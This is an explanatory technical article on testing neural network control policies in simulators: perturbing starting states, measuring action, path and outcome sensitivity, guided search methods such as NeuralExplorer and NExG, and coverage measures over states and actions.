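# Coverage-guided perturbation testing of neural network control policies

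## What it means to test a learned control policy

A control policy is a rule that determines a machine's next action from its current observations. Engineers long wrote such rules by hand, as formulas or lookup tables. In many newer systems, the rule is a trained neural network that takes in sensor readings or a camera image and outputs a steering angle, an engine command or a joint speed. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) lists cars, industrial plants, power grids and medical devices among the places where engineers use neural networks or hope to.

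A neural network policy learns its logic in training, so nobody can check it by reading it line by line. Formal verification tries to prove that the policy satisfies a safety property in every case. Most of the verification methods reviewed in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) need the network's internal weights, a formal model of its surroundings, or both. Testing requires less information but gives weaker guarantees, because a tester only runs the policy in a simulator and looks for runs that go wrong. Perturbation testing generates those runs by slightly altering the situations from which the policy starts, and coverage guidance favours situations or behaviour unlike those already tried.

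### States, actions and episodes

The environment is everything the policy acts on, which in nearly all of this research means a simulator. At each time step the environment is in some state, for example the positions and speeds of all the cars on a street. The policy reads the state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number designed to be high for good behaviour. A driving simulator might add reward for progress along the route and subtract it for collisions and running red lights. An episode is one full run of this exchange, which repeats until the machine reaches its goal, something goes badly wrong or the step limit runs out. Engineers call the arrangement a closed loop because each action changes the next state that the policy reads.

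The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. A deterministic policy π is a function from states to actions. From a starting state s₀, each step t = 0, 1, …, M − 1 runs as follows:

aₜ = π(sₜ),  rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The last expression means that the environment draws the next state from a probability distribution. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, looking for one with a high expected total reward Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Other policies learn from labelled examples or by copying a human expert. A tester doesn't change the finished policy but can still use the reward, since a run with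 an unusually low total probably came close to failure even if nothing crashed.

If T is random, the same initial state can lead to success in one run and failure in the next, so a tester cannot reliably reproduce the failure. For this reason, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, fixed the random seeds of two of their simulators. They knew of no way to remove the randomness entirely from CARLA, a driving simulator.

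Many papers also use the word "state" loosely and write S for both the state and the observation. Strictly, the state is the full condition of the environment, and the observation is the part of it that the policy reads, such as one camera frame.

### Why tests for image classifiers do not carry over

An image classifier takes one image and returns one label, so each test compares that label with the correct one. Early tests of driving networks worked in much the same way. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a network that steered left for one road image and right, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. Steering right was clearly wrong, but whether a car would have hit the guardrail depends on what the network did in the following frames.

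In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) measured how often wrong steering commands lead to collisions. They took a driving policy that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition and ran it 1,000 times from random starts, for ten seconds or 100 frames each. In randomly chosen frames, they forced the steering fully left or fully right. No run ended in a collision when they forced 1% of frames. The collision rate was 1.5% with 5% of frames forced, 2.3% with 10%, 6.0% with 25%, and still only 11.5% with half. A test that flagged every odd steering command would therefore report many harmless ones. However, scattered jerks to the left and right presumably cancel out to some extent, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a policy that errs in the same direction frame after frame.

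Small errors are dangerous in a closed loop because they can build up over a run in which no individual output looks alarming. A steering bias too small to matter in any single frame moves the car slightly off its line, and the next observation comes from the displaced position. If training included few such positions, the next action may be worse.

The policy's actions also determine which states it reaches. Testers therefore can't assemble its test inputs in advance, as they can for an image classifier, whose outputs don't change the test images. Two policies started from the same state soon reach different states, and retraining a policy changes which states it will reach. The tester controls the starting state and perhaps some settings, and then has to let the policy run.

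This also limits the search methods. Pei and colleagues followed gradients to find their misjudged images. Gradients show how to change each input number to push the network's output in a chosen direction. In a closed loop, the gradient would have to pass through the transition function at every step, and Pang and colleagues point out that this function is often unavailable and not differentiable. Testers therefore rely mostly on organised trial and error.

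### Test cases, oracles and the unsafe region

A test case x is one starting state or environment setting from which the policy runs to the end of an episode. Each run produces a path, the sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which most papers call a trajectory. An oracle is the rule for judging from the path whether the run was a failure. Many papers call failures "crashes", even when nothing collides.

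Let X be the space of possible test cases. The unsafe region U is the subset of X from which the policy fails:

U = {x in X : the oracle marks the path from x as a failure}

The failure rate is the probability that a test case drawn from a stated distribution D lands in U. It depends on both the policy and D, so the same policy can have different failure rates on dry and wet roads.

Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the unsafe region for one small problem, in which a policy lands a simulated spacecraft. Each test case consists of the two components of the force that pushes the craft at the start. They ran the policy with four million evenly spaced forces. About 0.5% of the runs failed, and the failures were unevenly spread, with a dense patch in one corner of the map. This kind of mapping is impractical for larger test cases. If a test case had 15 numbers instead of two, a grid of only ten values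 per number would need 10¹⁵ runs.

U depends on the oracle as well as on the policy. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues counted collisions with vehicles and buildings as failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) also counted any run in which the car did not reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that stops safely short of its destination and never moves again fails only under the second rule, so the two papers' failure counts measure different things.

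A failure is also weak evidence of a flaw in the policy if no policy could have avoided it. Pang and colleagues therefore require by definition that a test case be solvable, meaning that an optimal policy would complete it safely. They enforce this when constructing test cases. In a walking task, for instance, they keep the first stretch of ground flat and put flat ground between obstacles. Kang and colleagues instead ran a second, independently trained policy on the same test case and counted a failure only when that policy succeeded. This check is conservative because it can discard genuine failures that both policies share, and the second policy for CARLA failed 2.5% of random tests.

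### What a tester can perturb

A perturbation is a small change made to see what it does to the policy's behaviour. Testers can apply one in four places.

- The starting state: where each car stands, how fast an aircraft is flying.
- The environment's settings: the terrain, the weather, the route.
- The observation: what the policy reads during the run, while the true state stays as it was. A faulty sensor has this effect, and so does an attacker who tampers with a camera image.
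- The action: what the machine does, whatever the policy put out. The forced steering in the CARLA experiment was a perturbation of this kind.

Attacks on observations and actions have a separate literature. Kang and colleagues describe one method that uses a network's gradients to alter its observations so that the best action becomes less probable, and another that searches for the worst combination of actions in a team of machines. Work on coverage-guided testing mostly perturbs the starting state and the environment's settings. The papers tend to group these under the term "initial state", because a tester fixes both before the run begins and can write them as one list of numbers.

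According to Pang and colleagues, the main reason to change only the start of a run is that changing the scene partway through makes the frames before and after inconsistent, so a failure may not correspond to anything that could happen on a road. When only the start changes, the simulator's physics produces everything that follows. They concede that this approach may miss some faults. For example, it is hard to make a pedestrian step out in the seventh second by slightly moving parked cars at time zero.

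How small a perturbation is depends on the units. For CARLA, Pang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the vehicles' starting positions. For the walking robot, they added whole numbers between 0 and 4 to the codes for ground type, which can replace flat ground with stairs. Perturbations can also be used to estimate sensitivity, which is how much the action, path or outcome changes when the state changes slightly.

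### The recurring test environments

Five environments turn up again and again in this research.

| Environment | Task of the policy | What a test case sets | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Rock an underpowered car back and forth until it climbs out of a valley | Starting position and speed (2 numbers, of which Kang and colleagues vary only the position) | Car has not passed a set point after 200 steps |
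| BipedalWalker | Walk a two-legged robot over rough ground | The terrain (15 numbers) | Robot falls within 300 steps |
| Lunar Lander | Fire a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad | The initial force (2 numbers, with the landscape fixed) | Craft crashes or leaves the field of view |
| ACAS Xu | Advise an aircraft when and how sharply to turn away from another | Starting positions and speeds (4 numbers) | Aircraft collide |
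| CARLA | Drive a car through simulated city traffic | Route, weather and vehicle positions (66 numbers in one setup) | Collision; in some papers also a missed destination |

ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose original version uses a very large table. Testers study a version that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which need much less memory.

Kang and colleagues' CARLA setup uses 66 numbers, 63 of which they alter, while Mazouni and Gotlieb report 406 for theirs, so CARLA results in different papers can come from searches of very different size. CARLA is also slow. In twelve hours of random testing, Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 test cases in MountainCar and 445,000 in BipedalWalker, but fewer than 2,400 in CARLA. Spending a second of computation on choosing each test case would therefore greatly reduce the number of runs in MountainCar and BipedalWalker,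 but only slightly reduce it in CARLA.

### Random testing, fuzzing and the origin of coverage

Random testing draws each test case independently from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results. The share of draws that fail is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Kang and colleagues drew 1,000 random test cases per policy and estimated failure rates of 1.1% in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA. At a failure rate p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average, which is about 63 in BipedalWalker and 14 in CARLA. At a rate of one in a million, it takes a million runs, so a search guided by earlier results becomes more appealing. Random testing is the natural baseline for such a search, but Kang and colleagues found that papers proposing new methods often leave it out.

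Fuzzing began as random testing. By the 1950s, programmers had noticed that random punch cards were good at exposing faults, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The word "fuzz" dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 Unix utilities after line noise had caused crashes during remote logins. About a third of the programs they tested crashed or hung, as *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) recounts. Newer, coverage-guided fuzzers keep a pool of stored inputs, called seeds. They alter a seed, run the program on the result, and add the altered input to the pool if it produces interesting behavior. Shafique, Miller and Heymann applied both random and coverage-guided fuzzing to the same ten Linux utilities in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026). In research on learned policies, "fuzzing"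 usually means the coverage-guided kind, so papers can contrast fuzzing with random testing without contradiction.

For ordinary software, "interesting" usually means that the input executed code that no earlier input had reached. Code coverage is the percentage of a program's code that a set of tests executes, and programmers have measured it since at least 1963. They count statements, branches (both outcomes of every if), or whole routes through the program. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a fault that appears only when the input is one particular 32-bit number. A random test hits that number about once in four billion tries, but a coverage report shows that the tests never entered the branch containing the fault. Safety standards for aircraft and car software call for coverage measurements for reasons like this.

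Code coverage is close to useless for a neural network. The network's code is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and every input runs through all of them. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead, treating one as covered once its output exceeds a threshold. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected 89 papers that took up this approach between 2017 and 2025. They also recorded a dip in the number of papers in 2021, when researchers began to doubt that the measures were reliable.

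Applying coverage to policies also requires choosing what to count, such as neurons, the states the policy visits, the actions it takes or whole paths. States are harder to count than program statements because a program has a finite number of statements, while a quantity like a car's position varies continuously. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early attempt, addressed this problem by reducing many-dimensional states to fewer dimensions before measuring how much of the space the tests had reached.

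## Sensitivity: what a small change of state does

When a tester moves a car's starting position by one centimetre and reruns the policy, the first steering command may change, the car may end up on another part of the road, or the episode may end in a collision that the original run avoided. Papers call each of these effects sensitivity. They often occur together, but a policy can show a large effect of one kind and none of another.

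### Actions, paths and outcomes

Action sensitivity is the change in the policy's action per unit change in the state it reads. For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, it is the ratio

‖π(s + Δs) − π(s)‖ / ‖Δs‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. As Δs shrinks, the ratio comes to depend only on the direction of the change and on the policy's Jacobian J. This is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ, which gives the rate at which each action number moves with each state number. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, sum the squares of its entries to get a single figure.

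The policy's Lipschitz constant is the highest value of the ratio over all pairs of states. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) calls a policy Lipschitz-constrained if some finite number caps the ratio. A local constant caps the ratio only in the neighbourhood of one state. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that one global constant cannot fit every region well.

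The slope of a policy's output is not a useful measure of sensitivity when its actions are discrete. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, choose from a short list of advisories such as "weak left", so a small change of state either leaves the advisory the same or switches it to another. A tester can instead measure the share of small perturbations that change the advisory.

Path sensitivity is the gap between two runs after t steps. Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, write ξ(x, t) for the state that the closed loop reaches at time t from the start x, and define

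Φ(x, v, t) = ξ(x + v, t) − ξ(x, t)

where v is the perturbation of the start. This quantity depends on the environment as well as the policy. A common summary of it is the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the average exponential rate at which a tiny gap grows. After t steps the gap is roughly e^(λt) times its original size, so a positive λ means that neighbouring runs spread apart and a negative one means that they converge.

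Outcome sensitivity is the change in an episode's total reward or in the oracle's verdict. MDPFuzz, the fuzzer built by Pang and colleagues, runs the policy from s and from s + Δs, and computes |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖, where r and r_Δ are the total rewards of the two runs. It uses this ratio to decide which seeds to alter more often. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, who replicated MDPFuzz, define sensitivity as |r − r_Δ|, without dividing by ‖Δs‖.

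### A worked example

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, and u the correction that the policy applies. Suppose the next distance is

x′ = 1.1x + u

Without any correction, the drift grows by 10% per step. The policy u = −0.6x has an action sensitivity of 0.6. Under this policy, x′ = 0.5x, so the gap between two runs halves at each step, and after ten steps less than a thousandth of it is left.

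The policy u = −0.05x has an action sensitivity of 0.05. Its closed loop is x′ = 1.05x, so gaps grow as 1.05ᵗ and are about 11 times as wide after 50 steps. It reacts less than the first policy but has a higher path sensitivity, because its corrections are too small to stop the drift. Path sensitivity also depends on the direction of the action. The policy u = +0.6x steers the wrong way, and its gaps grow about 200-fold in ten steps, although its action sensitivity is 0.6, the same as the first policy's.

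The effect of a small change in starting position depends on the scoring rule. If each step earns a reward of −|x|, starting a small distance δ further out lowers the total reward over 50 steps by about 2δ under u = −0.6x and about 209δ under u = −0.05x. An oracle might instead mark a run as a failure if the car strays more than a metre from the centre within those 50 steps. Under u = −0.05x, the car then fails from any start more than about 8.7 cm out. Moving the start from 8 to 9 cm therefore turns a pass into a failure, but moving it from 2 to 3 cm or from 50 to 51 cm does not change the result.

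The same calculation applies when the state is a vector. One step turns a small gap δ into approximately (F + GJ)δ, where F and G are the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and the action, and J is the policy's Jacobian. Path sensitivity therefore depends on F and G as well as J, so it cannot be determined from the policy alone.

All three policies in the example also output the same action, zero, at the centre of the lane, so you could not tell them apart using recordings of an expert who never leaves the centre. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves more generally that a policy learned by copying an expert can, on some problems, have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the environment is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. This holds for every learning algorithm that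 returns simple, smooth policies.

### When a sensitivity figure misleads

A policy that accelerates at full power regardless of its input has zero action sensitivity everywhere, but it drives into the wall. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested a similar controller, which takes no actions, on several simulated machines. Its Lyapunov exponent was zero, and it earned much less reward than the trained policies.

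The opposite case is a car approaching a traffic island that it can pass on either side. A policy that goes left from just left of the centre line and right from just right of it has a huge action sensitivity at that line. Two runs that start close together on opposite sides of the line are soon several metres apart, but both end safely with the same reward. A tester who looked only for sharp changes in action would waste time here. This is harmless only if the policy sticks to its choice. If sensor noise flips the choice in every frame, the car may head straight for the island.

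The forced-steering experiment in CARLA showed that a closed loop often corrects for even large changes of action. In one run, Pang and colleagues changed the steering command from 0.02, almost straight ahead, to 0.5 at the two-second mark, and the car straightened out within the next few frames.

A start deep inside the unsafe region may show no outcome sensitivity because every neighbour also fails, and path sensitivity can be low there too. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trained simulated humanoids with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). On the walking task, the SAC humanoid scored 920 out of a possible 1,000 with an exponent of 0.192, which means a tiny gap doubles in less than four steps. The PPO humanoid scored 28 with an exponent of 0.012. Judged by path sensitivity alone, the PPO policy looks 16 times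 better, although it had not learned to walk. Its exponent is presumably low because a robot lying on the ground stays there whatever its exact starting position.

Among policies that already work, sensitivity was more closely connected with failure. GIFT retrains a finished policy with a new reward for staying near its own best run. This lowered the SAC walker's exponent on the humanoid task from 0.192 to 0.003 and raised its score slightly, to 940. Young and Pugeault attribute the improvement across the SAC humanoid tasks to fewer falls. The method was less reliable with PPO. On the walking task of a simpler two-legged robot, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 after retraining.

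The effect also depends on which copy of the state the tester perturbs. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One test added noise to the hand position that the arm reports to the policy. At the middle of five noise levels, the eight policies that ran every task had an average success rate of 0.931, compared with 0.932 without noise. For one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, even completely corrupting the reported position made no difference. But adding 2 cm of noise to the motor controller's own estimate of the position cut that policy's success rate from 0.960 to 0.470.

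Cui and colleagues suggest that the policies locate the arm by camera and hardly use the reported position. Zero sensitivity to an input can therefore mean that the policy doesn't use it, and isn't evidence of how well the policy would perform if the arm really were somewhere else. One policy, X-VLA, was an exception to the average result, and its success rate fell from 0.976 to 0.927 over the five noise levels. Because these rates cover hundreds of episodes, some individual runs may have changed from success to failure while others changed from failure to success.

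### Estimating sensitivity

A tester with access to the network's weights can compute action sensitivity directly, because automatic differentiation, which supplies gradients during training, also gives the Jacobian at any chosen state. Xie and colleagues used this method to penalise large Jacobians while training simulated humanoids, then measured jitter as the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control. The penalty reduced that share from 27.1% to 5.6% in a table tennis footwork drill and from 8.8% to 2.1% in walking. With the penalty, each round of training took about one and a half times as long.

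They also tried a penalty that needs less computation because it measures the Jacobian in only one randomly sampled direction at a time. With this penalty, jitter was still 21.0% in the footwork drill, and in walking it was 9.5%, slightly worse than with no penalty. Jitter measures action sensitivity only indirectly. In a backflip, the body's state changes so quickly that the actions also have to change quickly, even under a policy with a small Jacobian.

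The weights also give an upper bound on action sensitivity across all states, which can help extend a test result to nearby starting states. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) computes this bound by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these factors together. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) warns that the bound may be far above the true sensitivity. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute 10x, with negative values set to zero, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so the true sensitivity is zero, but the layer factors are 10 and 2, which gives a bound of 20.

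A tester without access to the weights has to use finite differences, which means changing one state number slightly, running again, and dividing the change in the result by the change in the input. Covering n numbers takes n + 1 evaluations. For action sensitivity, each evaluation is a quick query to the network. For path or outcome sensitivity, each is a full episode, so a test case of 15 numbers needs 16 episodes.

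MDPFuzz uses a single random perturbation per seed to estimate sensitivity, which takes little compute but is imprecise. If the total reward varies smoothly with n state variables on the same scale, the slope in a random direction is about 1/√n of the steepest slope (as a root-mean-square average), or roughly a quarter when n is 15. In some directions it is almost zero. Averaging over many perturbations gives a steadier estimate but uses runs that could have tested new cases.

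Mistakes in these estimates are easy to overlook, because a wrong sensitivity doesn't stop a fuzzer from running. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found such a mistake in MDPFuzz's code for Coop Navi, a task in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The program computed the perturbed start but never reset the simulator to it. A second bug masked the effect. If the developers had fixed only the second bug, every sensitivity in the task would have been zero.

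### Step size, units and chance

A perturbation has to be small enough to measure local behaviour and large enough to stand out from rounding errors. Young and Pugeault chose a perturbation of 10⁻⁴ to calculate their exponents. They followed each perturbation for 1,000 steps from 20 different starts and rescaled it every ten steps. Without rescaling, two diverging runs soon end up as far apart as the machine's range of motion allows, and the gap stops growing.

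The two versions of MDPFuzz's formula respond differently to step size. If a perturbation crosses the boundary of the unsafe region and the total reward drops by 100, the plain difference is 100 however small the step was. The version that divides by step size gives 1,000 for a step of 0.1 and 100,000 for a step of 0.001. Where reward changes smoothly with the state, the ratio stays steady and the plain difference shrinks with the step. Unless all perturbations have the same length, the two formulas can rank the same seeds in a different order.

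For some closed loops, no step size gives a stable estimate of sensitivity. Young and Pugeault tilted the torso of a simulated walking robot by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards differed considerably, although the policy and simulator were deterministic. When they varied the size of a single perturbation continuously, the total reward jumped up and down instead of changing smoothly.

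*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) explains theoretically why such jagged curves can appear when the policy's parameters change. The expected total reward can become non-differentiable when gaps between paths grow faster than the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, that is, when λ > −ln γ. With γ = 0.99, λ only has to exceed about 0.01. Above that threshold, a finite difference may reflect one tiny spike and be a poor guide to the surrounding region.

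With larger perturbations, the result depends heavily on the chosen size. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) shifted a robot's initial state under two policies and scored their robustness, with lower scores indicating greater sensitivity. The average score ranged from 13.6 to 89.0 across settings. A claim that a policy is sensitive to its starting state is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the shift.

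Units raise a similar problem. The walking robot's state combines positions in metres, angles in radians, and linear and angular speeds, and the usual formula for length adds their squares despite the different units. Recording positions in centimetres would make them dominate the total. Testers can divide each number by its typical range, but someone has to choose that range. Even with fixed units, length can be measured in several ways. If all 15 numbers in a test case change by 0.1, the size of the change is 0.1 by the largest entry, 0.39 by the usual Euclidean formula and 1.5 by the sum. These choices affect Lyapunov exponents less, because averaging over a long run shrinks the effect of a constant factor in the gap.

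In a random environment, two runs from the same state can earn different rewards. If the total rewards of repeated runs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by about 1.13σ on average. Under MDPFuzz's formula, this difference would count as sensitivity, and dividing by a small ‖Δs‖ would inflate it. Where the simulator allows it, using the same random seed for both runs removes the problem. In CARLA, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found no way to control which direction vehicles take at intersections. That leaves averaging many runs from each starting state, which reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of the number of runs.

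### Steering a run towards a chosen state

Goyal and Duggirala used path sensitivity to search for particular behaviour. They asked how the start must change to move a later point on the path by a chosen amount v. They call the answer inverse sensitivity:

Φ⁻¹(xₜ, v, t) = ξ⁻¹(xₜ + v, t) − ξ⁻¹(xₜ, t)

Here xₜ is the state at time t, and ξ⁻¹ traces the closed loop backwards from xₜ to the starting state. In the lane example with u = −0.05x, moving the car by 1 cm at step 50 requires changing its starting position by less than 1 mm, while with u = −0.6x, moving it by 1 cm at step 10 requires a change of more than 10 metres. If a policy corrects well, it is hard to make it fail by changing the starting state, and the required start may lie outside the permitted range.

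The definition assumes a deterministic system in which two different starting states never lead to the same state at the same time. Two recorded runs are enough to compute an inverse sensitivity without running the simulator backwards. The inverse sensitivity for the difference between their states at time t is the difference between their starting states. Shorter sections of the same runs provide more examples. NeuralExplorer trains a second neural network on these examples, typically from 30 or 50 runs, to predict Φ⁻¹.

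The search then starts from a random state, simulates the run and measures how far the state at time t is from the target. The network predicts the change in the starting state that would close this distance, and the search simulates again from the new state. It repeats this until the run passes close enough to the target or the budget runs out. To look for failures, a tester picks targets from the forbidden states.

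Only two of NeuralExplorer's 14 benchmarks had neural network controllers, a version of MountainCar and a quadrotor drone. After five rounds, the distance to the target had fallen to 3–12% of its original value for the car and 2–13% for the drone, depending on the target. The paper's conclusion mentions relative errors below 20% for the networks trained to predict sensitivity, but its tables give an average of 70% for inverse sensitivity in MountainCar. The search still got close to the targets, probably because each new simulation corrected the previous prediction.

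Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, improved the method after noticing that NeuralExplorer's searches sometimes stalled near the target. Its prediction error did not vanish as the requested movement shrank, so close to the target the error could exceed the step still needed. NExG's network learns only the direction of the change, and only from pairs of runs that start very close together. The search itself goes as follows:

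1. Simulate a run and compute w, the vector from its state at time t to the target.
2. Multiply w by a scaling factor s between 0 and 1 to get a smaller step.
3. Use the network to move the start so that the later state should shift by this step. Do this p times without simulating, and bring the start back into the permitted range if it leaves it.
4. Simulate from the new start, recompute w, and repeat until the run is close enough to the target.

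With exact predictions, each round would multiply the remaining distance by 1 − sp. Goyal and colleagues prove that imperfect predictions can also work. Their theorem assumes that a gap between two starts grows by at least a factor η₁ and at most a factor η₂ by time t. The prediction may have a relative error ε_rel and an absolute error ε_abs. If γ = 1 − ε_rel·η₂/η₁ is positive (this γ is not the discount factor), the distance to the target after k rounds is at most

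(1 − spγ)ᵏ · d + ε_abs·η₂ / (γs)

where d is the initial distance. The first term shrinks towards zero, and the second is a floor that the search may never get below. The theorem also requires an unrestricted choice of starts, an absolute error that isn't too large, and a scaling factor within certain limits.

The condition on γ is strict. The relative error has to be smaller than η₁/η₂, the ratio between the weakest and the strongest stretching of gaps. NExG's networks had average relative errors of 4–17%. If those were worst-case errors, the theorem would hold for ratios η₂/η₁ of up to about 24 for the best network and 6 for the worst. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the search can fail badly in chaotic systems. At an exponent of 0.066, which Young and Pugeault measured for a SAC-trained walking robot, tiny gaps grow more than 500,000-fold in 200 steps, so the relative error would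 have to be below about two in a million.

NExG worked well on 20 nonlinear benchmarks with neural network controllers, including pendulums, a unicycle and adaptive cruise control. The states had two to six variables, and all targets were reachable. Over 250 searches per benchmark, NExG's final distance from the target averaged 0.3–3.9% of the initial distance, after 4–17 simulations. NeuralExplorer's averaged 4.3–22.5%, after 10–30 simulations. With NExG's settings of s = 0.5 and p = 2, exact predictions would have reached the target in one round, so it needed the additional simulations because its predictions were imperfect.

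A second comparison tested NExG against S-TaLiRo, an established tool that looks for violations of a safety rule by random sampling and optimisation. Each benchmark had a small box of forbidden states and a time window. A run's score was its distance from violating the rule, with negative scores for violations. NExG's average score was negative on 17 of the 20 benchmarks and S-TaLiRo's on nine, though a negative average doesn't mean that every search succeeded. The three benchmarks where NExG's average stayed positive included the cruise controller with the deepest network. NExG needed 3–34 simulations on average, against 8–150 for S-TaLiRo.

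These counts exclude the runs needed to train NExG, which simulates 40 starts and ten close neighbours of each, or 440 runs per benchmark, before the first search. On one cruise control benchmark, where NExG used 15 simulations and S-TaLiRo used all 150, NExG's total including training falls below S-TaLiRo's after four searches. On the easiest two-number benchmarks, this takes about 50 searches or more. NExG is therefore most useful to an engineer who wants to run many searches on the same policy, since the trained predictor works for any target. Retraining the policy changes the closed loop, so the predictor then needs new training runs.

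## Coverage of states and actions

To measure coverage, a tester chooses a space, divides it into parts and reports the fraction of those parts that a set of tests has reached. For a control policy, the tester can choose from at least four spaces: the possible test cases, the states that the runs visit, the actions that the policy takes, and the pairs of state and action. The same tests can cover most of one space and little of another, so a figure such as "90% coverage" is hard to interpret unless the tester names the space.

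### Four spaces to cover

Varied test cases can still lead a policy through similar states, most clearly in a simulated humanoid. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) created each humanoid test case by adding 24 changes of position and 23 of velocity to a standing pose, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Test cases spread evenly over this range would cover the starting poses, but the runs could still vary little. Every run would start from nearly the same pose, and a policy that walks well would settle into a similar stride each time. The tests would then miss other states, such as those of a robot that has just tripped.

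In MountainCar, one test case covers a tiny part of the possible starting states, but a single run passes through a wide range of positions and speeds because the car has to rock back and forth. Action coverage is higher still. In the version with three actions (push left, push right, coast), one run will normally use both pushes, which already covers 67% of the actions.

The policy limits how many state-action pairs tests can cover. Suppose a tester divides the car's states into 100 cells, which makes 300 pairs with the three actions. If a deterministic policy picks the same action throughout a cell, the other two pairs for that cell can never occur. Tests that visit every cell would then cover only a little over a third of the pairs, with the excess coming from cells in which the policy switches between actions. The tester could override the policy to reach the missing pairs, but those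 actions would not be the policy's own choices.

Papers don't always distinguish between these spaces. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) report "state coverage" for five policies in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. For four, they divided the state space into a grid. For the fifth, which controls the walking robot in BipedalWalker, they measured coverage of the ground types that a test case can set, although the policy's input is 24 numbers describing the robot's body and surroundings.

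### Counting sections and cells

Shi, Yin and Zheng proposed six counting measures in 2024. Two of the ideas behind them, boundaries and sections, come from *DeepGauge* (2018), which applied them to neuron outputs. The formulas here follow Guo and colleagues' verbal definitions of the six measures and count sections one dimension at a time, as *DeepGauge* does.

Let the state consist of n numbers and the action of m numbers. During training, state number i ranged from a lowest value lᵢ to a highest value hᵢ. State boundary coverage is the share of these range ends that the tests reached or passed:

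(number of low ends reached + number of high ends reached) / 2n

For k-multisection state coverage, the tester cuts each range from lᵢ to hᵢ into k equal sections and counts the sections with at least one visited state:

(sections visited, summed over all n ranges) / (k · n)

Action boundary coverage and k-multisection action coverage apply the same formulas to the action numbers, so their denominators are 2m and k · m. State-action coverage counts combinations:

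(different state-action pairs visited) / (all possible state-action pairs)

With continuous numbers, the tester has to divide both spaces into cells before counting pairs. The sixth measure, optimized state coverage, deals with relations among the state's dimensions. The tester takes t of the n state numbers at a time and counts the cells that their sections form together:

(combined cells visited) / (C(n, t) · kᵗ)

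C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions out of n. Setting t = 1 gives k-multisection state coverage, t = 2 gives pairwise coverage, and t = n gives a full grid.

The choice of t matters even for a car with only a position and a speed. Suppose each is divided into ten sections, and the tests visit ten states in which position and speed rise together, from the lowest of both to the highest of both. These states cover all 20 sections, so coverage is 100% at t = 1. At t = 2, which counts pairs of position and speed sections, they cover ten of 100 pairs, so coverage is 10%. The tests never tried a high speed at a low position, but coverage at t = 1 doesn't measure such combinations.

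Because the ranges come from training, the coverage measures record little about states outside them. In MountainCar, for example, the simulator allows positions from −1.2 to 0.6. If the car never went left of −0.9 in training, k-multisection coverage does not count a state at −1.1, even though the policy has no experience there. Boundary coverage does count that state, but after the first state beyond −0.9, any others add nothing.

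The ranges can also be too wide. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random and reaches states that the finished policy never enters. These states widen the ranges and add sections that no test case can reach, so the maximum possible score may be well below 100%, by an unknown amount. Retraining changes the ranges too. If coverage drops from 80% to 70% after retraining, the new policy may have explored more widely in training while the tests visited the same states as before.

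*DeepCruiser* (2018) counts differently. It deals with recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next, and it groups these internal states into abstract ones. Its basic measure is

|Ŝ_T ∩ Ŝ_M| / |Ŝ_M|

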